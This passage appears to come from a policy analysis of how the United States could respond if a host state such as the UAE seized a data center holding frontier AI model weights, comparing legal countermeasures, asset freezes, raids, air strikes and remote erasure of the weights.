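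- The host must have broken an international obligation. If it expropriated the servers lawfully and paid for them, there is no right to countermeasures.
- The purpose must be to make the host comply, and the home state must stop once it does.
- The home state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may act at once if it urgently needs to preserve its rights.
- The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force.

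If a seizure injures a company rather than the state itself, the company must generally try the host's courts first, unless they offer no realistic prospect of a remedy. This could delay countermeasures, but not ordinary sanctions that break no obligation.

An asset freeze is the most powerful of these tools, and it meets the reversibility condition because the owner keeps title. Ten days after militants took the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian government assets. The settlement that freed the hostages returned much of the money and set up a claims tribunal in The Hague, which later awarded more than $2 billion to American claimants. US law still lets a president order a freeze within hours. Confiscation is much harder and generally requires armed hostilities or an attack on the United States.

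Proportionality could limit the size of a freeze over a single site. The chips and servers at the 100 MW site in the earlier example cost $2.5 billion, while the UAE has about $1 trillion invested in the United States, or 400 times as much. If a freeze costs the UAE 1% of the frozen assets a year, as assumed earlier, freezing all of its investments would cost it $10 billion a year, which would exceed the value of the hardware within a few months. A freeze of a few billion dollars would be much easier to justify. The United States might still freeze everything and argue that the theft of a frontier model was a far greater injury than the model's price suggested.

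### A raid, a strike or remote erasure

To deny the host the model, the home state or the owner would have to send soldiers, bomb the site or erase the weights remotely by one of the methods described earlier.

| | Speed | Legality | Risk of escalation | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid | Days or weeks to prepare | Unlawful without valid consent, self-defense or Security Council approval | Very high, since soldiers may die or be captured | Removes or destroys the copies that the soldiers find |
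| Strike on the site | Hours or days | The same, and the site must also be a military objective | Very high, since it may kill civilians in a partner country | Destroys some or all copies on the site |
| Remote erasure by the owner | Seconds or minutes, if the servers are connected | Usually lawful until a local court forbids it | Low | Erases the copies on the servers it reaches |

Soldiers could not bring much of the hardware home. A 72-chip rack of this type weighs about 1.4 metric tons, so the 490 racks at the 100 MW site weigh nearly 700 tons. Moving them would take about nine loads on a C-17, a large US military transport plane, and the soldiers would have to hold the building and an airfield while they disconnected the racks. They would more likely destroy the chips and look for drives, without knowing whether they had found them all.

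A strike needs less time on the ground but depends on access to bases. US forces near Stargate UAE use Al Dhafra, an Emirati air base, and the UAE would be very unlikely to let them bomb Abu Dhabi from it. The strikes on Amazon's data centers also suggest that bombing is an unreliable way to destroy files. Customers permanently lost the data stored only in one of Amazon's three UAE zones, but six months after the attack Amazon was still trying to recover resources in the other two. Some model weights at a damaged site might also survive.

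Remote erasure by the owner is faster, cheaper and less likely to start a war than armed force. The legal position changes if the host has already cut the owner off and the home state's intelligence services break into the servers to delete the files. France and other states that treat any unauthorized access as a breach of sovereignty would consider the break-in itself unlawful. If the seizure was illegal, the home state could defend the operation as a countermeasure and argue that the deletion is reversible, because the developer has the original files and could supply them again. Permanently disabling the chips would be harder to defend.

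None of the three retrieves weights that the host has already copied elsewhere. A host with readable weights could copy them to a drive in another city before a raid or strike.
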